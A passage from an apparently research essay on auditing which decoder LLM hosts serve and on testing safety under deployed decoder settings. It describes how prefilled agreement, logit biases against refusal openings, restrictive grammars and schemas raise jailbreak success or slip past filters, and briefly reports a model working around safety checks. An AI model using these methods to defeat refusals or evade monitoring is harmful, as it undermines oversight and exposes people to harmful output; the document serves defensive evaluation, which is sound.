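*DiFR* gets more information from each token by reproducing the host's random numbers. Many serving engines use the same rule as the Gumbel watermark and pick the token with the highest $\ell_i + T g_i$, where $\ell_i$ is its logit, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ a random number. If the host reveals its random seed, a verifier can calculate the same numbers. The verifier runs the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model and finds the token $v$ that should have won at each position. If the host returned token $c$, the score is

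$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c)$$

The score is zero when the tokens match, which happens more than 98% of the time with an honest host. Rounding can flip a near tie and produce a small score. A large score, or many small ones, suggests that the host used different weights or settings.

The researchers tested three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With at most 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated honest hosts from ones that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. Compressing only the stored results of earlier computation had a subtler effect, which typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

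Small changes to the decoder were harder to catch. When honest hosts used a mix of GPUs, the standard score for Qwen3-30B-A3B could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a simulated bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Matching the verifier's hardware to the host's solved both problems. A simpler measure, the average probability the trusted copy gives to the host's tokens, caught both changes even on mixed hardware and needs no seed. But a dishonest host can evade it by compressing the model and adjusting the temperature until the average looks normal.

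Even an honest host can fail such a check. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM produced deviations about as large as those from compressing the stored results. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how much deviation is acceptable.

A customer without access to seeds can still send greedy requests to the host of an open model and check the answers in the same way. The formula then includes no random numbers, so the check can expose different weights but not a host that ignores the requested temperature or top-p on other requests. Another version of *DiFR* compares the network's internal values and detects 4-bit compression from only two tokens. It cannot verify sampling, because a host could choose the tokens by any method and compute the correct internal values afterward.

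### Developers and resellers

The developer of an open model can also compare the companies that host it. *DiFR* describes a comparison by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference implementation. Moonshot measured similarity with coarse statistics on how the model called tools. These suit a model used in agents, but a vendor could match them and still alter the model's prose or refusals. The scores also don't show whether the weights, the decoder or the tool software caused a difference.

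With closed models, outsiders can compare a reseller's answers with those of the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer commercial models. It used Gao and colleagues' equality test and LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that helps identify which model is answering. The equality test covered three services and eight model configurations, using math, science and harmful requests. The answers that one service sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from the official ones on both math and science, consistent with the LLMmap results.

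According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a provider serves the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled answers. A failure is also ambiguous, since a reseller might run the right model but ignore the customer's temperature setting.

Neither approach can check the official service. Outsiders can compare its current answers with earlier ones, which may reveal that something changed but not whether the company uses the decoder it describes. In principle, a cryptographic proof could verify the computation without revealing the weights. But one such system, zkLLM, needs about half an hour per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, so a 2,000-token answer would take about six weeks.

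## Whether safety evaluations should test the deployed decoder

Outsiders often can't tell which decoder a company uses, but the company knows and could run its safety tests with the decoder its customers get. Published evaluations only partly show whether companies do this.

### What evaluators do now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights and differ only in their safeguards. Unless noted otherwise, its capability scores use "default sampling settings (temperature, top_p)" and average five trials. The description of the harmful-request tests gives the languages, system prompt and reasoning mode, but not the temperature or top-p. This omission matters less for the newest Claude models than for other models, because customers can't change those settings.

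Anthropic did vary the system prompt. It sent harmful requests in seven languages to the bare model and to the claude.ai version, whose system prompt includes safety instructions. The bare model gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time and the claude.ai version 99.53%, so the bare model failed about eleven times as often. The grading was strict, and many of the failed responses discouraged the harm but still gave too much practical detail. A system prompt isn't part of the decoder, but a single failure rate would have been badly wrong for one of the two groups of users.

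Anthropic's rule for testing reasoning modes is close to what a decoder test would need. If customers can switch reasoning on or off, the company tests both modes; otherwise, it tests only the mode they get. When it tests both, it pools the results into one figure, which can hide a difference between the modes.

A safety evaluation can use realistic prompts but a different decoder from the deployed one. OpenAI has worked on making the prompts realistic. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behavior based on simulated deployment with internal Codex traffic. OpenAI also reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to break the model.

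Larsen writes that public benchmarks typically send each prompt once, with a fixed seed and temperature. Li and colleagues tested 32 open models with the default settings recommended by each model's developer or supplied by vLLM, reasoning that most requests use them. Vals AI, an outside tester, lists a maximum effort setting and a temperature of 1.0 on its results page, *Claude Fable 5*. It also discloses that Claude Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable refused, so the scores reflect both models.

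### The argument and its premises

The case for testing the deployed decoder has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How safely a model behaves depends on its decoder.
2. The decoder in a safety test often differs from the one that users get.
3. Nobody can reliably predict the effect of that difference.
4. A test result therefore supports claims only about decoders like the one tested.

The first premise is clearly true of some controls. Li and colleagues found that forcing the start of a response multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average. For Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5%, so a test at default settings would have made one of the most vulnerable models look very safe. An ordinary Python grammar tripled attack success on hosted models. But the unsafe rate of the model Latif and colleagues tested hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1.

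The second premise is well supported for open models. Different engines apply different defaults, and about a third of the Llama services that Gao and colleagues audited failed their test. For closed models, the best evidence is the bugs in ChatGPT, Claude and Codex, which changed the served distribution without anyone changing a setting. How often companies deliberately test one decoder and ship another is unknown.

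The third premise needs the most qualification. Exact speculative decoding provably preserves the model's output probabilities, so a developer only has to check that the software works correctly. A grammar that doesn't allow refusals is also certain to eliminate them. It is much harder to predict what the model will write instead. Under a code grammar, GPT-5 often produced a harmless placeholder, while MiniMax-M2.7 mostly complied.

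Even temperature affects models differently. The table shows Larsen's flip rates by model. A flip rate is how often repeated answers to the same harmful prompt get different labels.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

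The effect of temperature on one of these models does not predict its effect on another. Gemma and Llama look equally stable at temperature 0, but Llama flips almost twice as often as Gemma at 1.0. Qwen 3 barely changes above 0.3.

In principle, a developer could calculate the effect of a new decoder from answers it already has. Let $t(x)$ be the probability of a complete answer under the tested decoder, $s(x)$ its probability under the served one, and $f(x)$ equal 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The harmful rate in deployment is then

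$$\sum_x s(x)\,f(x) = \sum_x t(x)\,\frac{s(x)}{t(x)}\,f(x)$$

so the developer can reuse the old answers and weight each one by $s(x)/t(x)$. This works for short outputs but breaks down for long ones. Suppose the test used no truncation, and the served decoder cuts off 2% of the probability at every step. After 200 tokens, only $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, of the old answers contain no excluded token. The others get a weight of zero, which leaves about 53 useful answers out of 3,000. In the opposite direction the method fails completely, because answers from the truncated decoder never contain the tokens that an untruncated one could add. Generating new answers is usually easier.

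The conclusion holds if "like" is defined strictly. Two decoders are alike if a proof shows that they give the same probabilities, or if measurements on the model in question show a negligible difference. Similar settings are weak evidence that two decoders are alike, because in Hollows's tests a modest increase in the repetition penalty broke most of a model's JSON.

Whether a safety evaluation must test the deployed decoder depends on the claim it supports. A researcher comparing two training methods can use any decoder and limit the claims to that decoder. A company that cites a test as grounds for releasing a product is making a claim about the product, so it needs results from the product's decoder.

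### Too many settings and unknown users

The most obvious objection is that there are too many configurations to test. Six controls with five values each give 15,625 combinations, and at 3,000 answers per combination a developer would need about 47 million answers.

Software testers face the same problem and often settle for covering every pair of values from different controls. Two controls with five values each have 25 such pairs, so testers need at least 25 configurations. For six such controls, 25 are also enough, because each configuration sets all six controls and covers 15 pairs at once. At 3,000 answers per configuration, the total is 75,000 answers. This approach can miss a failure that requires three particular settings together, and when a test reveals a failure, testers still have to work out which setting caused it.

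A smaller test plan changes one control at a time and tests only its extremes. This can miss the worst case, which isn't always at an extreme. Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers at temperature 1.3 than at 1.6, where the text became incoherent. The plan therefore needs to include at least one intermediate temperature.

Developers of open models may also not know which decoder settings their users will choose, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They argue that the developer should train the model to stay safe under different decoders, and their CodeShield does this for code grammars. A developer can also publish which decoders it tested, so that a company using another one knows it has to run its own test. Neither measure binds someone who downloads the weights to misuse them.

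A company that serves its own model is in a much better position to test the deployed decoder, because it decides which settings its interface accepts and can see in its logs which ones customers use. It can't test every schema, since customers can write an unlimited number of them, but it can at least group schemas by whether they allow a refusal or an "unknown" and test a few from each group.

### Worst-case tests and filters

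Another objection is that safety teams already look for the worst a model can do. If a model can't help build a weapon even with its refusals trained away, it hardly matters how the decoder affects those refusals. Developers already run such tests. Anthropic's automated audit also runs about 4,100 investigations per model and lets the investigating model write earlier turns as if the tested model had written them. Some investigations inserted text into Mythos 5.1's reasoning, which no commercial customer can do.

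This objection holds for dangerous knowledge that a model lacks. But Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, safety depends on how reliably refusals and filters work, and the decoder can change how reliable refusals are. Developers also learn little from a worst-case test about ordinary failures, such as a model inventing an order number when it is forced to call a tool.

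Which model appears safer can depend on whether the test measures the worst case or the deployed settings. Li and colleagues ranked models by their highest attack success rate across several ways of guiding the model's reasoning. This ranking suits someone worried about attackers, but a shop choosing a support model would care more about the rate at its own settings.

A stronger objection is that filters outside the decoder can block a harmful answer however the decoder produced it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives good evidence for such filters. SecureBio tested whether the model would help people evade the screening meant to catch biological misuse, and every variant with production safeguards refused throughout. OpenAI also monitors all tool use in the external deployment of GPT-6 Astra for signs of misalignment.

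Yet the same report shows why testing only the finished product is not enough. With the biological filters switched off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the screening-evasion requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. If SecureBio had tested only the variants with filters, it would have missed the problem, and the filters would have remained the only real protection.

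Filters also let through more harm when the model produces more of it. If a filter catches 99% of harmful answers, and a grammar raises the harmful share from 22% to 67%, the share that reaches users rises from 0.22% to 0.67%. This calculation assumes the filter works equally well on every kind of output, but attacks that hide harmful content in a schema can usually get past even a guard that reads the schema. Zhang and colleagues add that filtering delays responses, which some services won't accept, and people who run an open model can leave the filter out.

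### Fixed settings and fair comparisons

Standard decoder settings make models easier to compare. If one developer tests at temperature 0 and another at 1, a difference in their results might come from the temperature rather than the models. Developers who choose their own settings might also pick ones that make their models look safer.

But a fixed setting can favor one model over another. In Larsen's data, Llama is the second most stable of the four models at temperature 0 and the least stable at 1.0. Changing the reasoning effort, which is not strictly a decoder setting, can also reverse a ranking. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 scored slightly above Fable 5 at low and medium effort but below it at higher effort, where Fable 5.1 made more unrequested changes.

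A developer can meet both aims by reporting results for two configurations, one that all developers share, for comparison, and one that matches the product. If the product's default is the shared configuration, the second requires no extra work. Comparisons over time already take this kind of extra work, because Anthropic's figures for older models change when it updates its tests.

### A practical protocol

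The twelve configurations below would suit a service that lets customers change almost everything. Each one after the first changes one feature of the default.

| Configuration | Reason to test it |
|---|---|
| Default, through the live service | Most users get this, including its watermark and any bugs |
| Temperature 0 | Shows the most likely answer, which automated systems often use |
| Highest temperature at which text stays readable | Unlikely openings can lead to usable harmful answers |
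| Highest temperature allowed | Finds out whether the output is still coherent |
| Truncation off | Lets the decoder pick openings it normally discards |
| Strongest repetition penalty, after an earlier refusal | May suppress the words of that refusal |
| Logit biases against common refusal openings | Tests whether the model refuses in other words |
| Prefilled agreement | Skips the tokens that safety training changes most |
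| JSON schema with a free-text field | Allows a refusal, but in an unusual place |
| Schema with only fixed values | Rules out refusals and can force guesses |
| Standard Python grammar | Allows refusals only as code |
| Required tool call | Can produce invented arguments |

On the newest Claude models, seven of these are impossible, because customers can't set the temperature, truncation or logit biases, prefill responses, or force tool calls. A narrower interface therefore makes thorough testing much less work. A company that wants to keep more controls open would have to do more testing.

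The developer should send the requests through the same servers, engine and hardware as customer traffic, since a research copy may not have the live system's faults. The developer can record each filter's decision without letting the filter block the answer, so that one set of answers gives the failure rate both with and without filters. The test also needs harmless requests, because a decoder that makes the model refuse everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

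Other people can use the results only if the developer publishes the configuration. This includes the sampling settings, model and engine versions, numerical precision, system prompt, reasoning effort, full schemas and any fallback model. It also includes the judge model, which can affect the results. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its response at least once on 32% of prompts with one judge model and 27.3% with another.

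It also helps to decide in advance which failure rate would delay a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asks for this in Anthropic's biology tests. The new model scored somewhat higher on those tests, but it was unclear what score would have crossed the company's threshold.

After release, the developer has to repeat the test whenever the decoder changes, unless the developer can show that the new software selects the same tokens from the same logits. Replaying known answers and comparing the tokens is a quick first check.

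### What 36,000 answers can show

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tries, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With zero failures in 3,000 answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. Testing twelve configurations this way takes 36,000 answers, or 18 million tokens at 500 tokens each, plus any reasoning tokens. Li and colleagues made 4.6 million calls in their study, so this amount of computation is reasonable for a large developer. Time may be scarcer, since SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report.

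The 95% confidence level applies to each configuration separately. To be 95% confident that all twelve bounds hold, the developer needs about 5,500 answers per configuration, or 66,000 in total. One failure among 3,000 answers raises the bound for that configuration from 0.1% to 0.16%.

Zero failures is a realistic goal only for narrow, severe harms. At the rate Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt, 3,000 answers to its broad set of harmful requests would contain about 160 failures. When failures are this common, it makes more sense to compare failure rates between configurations. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 5% from one of 7% takes roughly 2,000 answers from each configuration.

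The developer can save money by starting with 300 answers per configuration, 3,600 in all. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, three or more failures among 300 would occur less than once in 200 tests. A configuration with that many failures needs fixing, and the developer can generate the remaining 2,700 answers only for configurations that look clean.

### Repeated answers and imperfect judges

The formula requires independent tries, and repeated answers to one prompt are only partly independent. Suppose a developer sends 300 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. The 0.1% bound then holds for the average over those 300 prompts, but not for new ones. If 1% of all possible prompts failed every time, a random selection of 300 would include none of them about 5% of the time, no matter how often the developer repeated each prompt. The bound for new prompts could therefore be as weak as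 1%.

In Anthropic's results on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific tasks, Fable 5.1 tried each task ten times and succeeded in 52.6% of the trials. If the 700 trials were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 percentage points. Anthropic reports 3.5 to 4.5 points, because models solve most of these tasks either nearly always or almost never. The 700 trials therefore give only about as much precision as 120 to 200 independent ones.

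A developer should therefore bound an average failure rate by sending 3,000 different prompts once each. Larsen instead recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That advice is right for determining how a model usually responds to a particular prompt. It isn't needed for an average over thousands of prompts, because answers that make some prompts look safer than they are balance out those that make others look more dangerous.

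Repetition is useful for a different purpose, finding out what a persistent user could get. If a model complies with a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 59 answers will comply. Doing this for 100 prompts adds 5,900 answers per configuration. Larsen found that simple features of prompts partly predict which ones are unstable. Requests of several sentences were less stable, and those with obviously harmful words were more stable, so a developer could concentrate repetition on long, innocuous-looking requests. The test needs real randomness, which a Gumbel watermark with a fixed key would remove.

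The judge may limit precision more than the number of answers does. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89.1% of labels, which is far too coarse for measuring a rate of 0.1%. If a judge recognizes a share $c$ of the harmful answers, the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{c\,n}$$

so a judge that misses half of them doubles the bound to 0.2%. False alarms cause extra work instead. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, people would have to read about 360 of the 36,000 answers. Li and colleagues took a majority vote of nine verdicts from the same judge, which reduces random errors but not the ones that the judge makes every time. To estimate $c$, people also have to read a sample of answers that the judge passed.

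Some failures are too rare for any such test. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Even at a rate of 0.01%, 3,000 answers would have only a 26% chance of including at least one case. Anthropic considers this an inherent limit of behavioral tests, since no feasible number of investigations could characterize the rarest behaviors well. A developer can learn about those behaviors only by monitoring live traffic, which comes from the deployed decoder.
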